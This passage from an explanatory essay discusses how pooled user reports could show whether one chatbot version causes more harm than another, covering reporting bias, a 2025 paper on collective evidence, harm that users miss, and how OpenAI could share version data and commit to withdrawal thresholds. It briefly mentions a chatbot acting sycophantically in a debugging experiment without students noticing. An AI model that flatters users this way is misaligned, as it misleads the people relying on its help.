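The figure still depends on who chooses to report. The number of reports per user is the rate of harm multiplied by the share of harmed people who report it. If a viral post made users of the new version three times as likely to send a report, the ratio would be 3 even if both versions did equal harm. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) works out what must be true of people's reporting before the reports can show that one group suffers more harm than another. Like the monitor for Reddit posts described earlier, the method lets analysts check the evidence as each report arrives.

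Pooled complaints leave out harm that nobody recognizes. Most of the students in the debugging experiment didn't notice that a chatbot was being sycophantic, so they would have had nothing to report. Relatives could report some of the harm that users miss. With pooling, the Utah mother who couldn't find a phone number for OpenAI would have had somewhere to send her complaint, and an analyst could have compared it with others about medication.

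An outside organization could collect such reports without OpenAI's permission, but to interpret them it would need OpenAI to attach the model version and relevant settings to each report and disclose how many people were using each version. Without those numbers, it couldn't tell whether 25 reports came from a tenth of users or half of them. If OpenAI ran the system itself, it would have the data but would also be judging its own product. It could reduce that problem by publishing the totals and committing in advance to investigate or withdraw a model if reports reached a set level.
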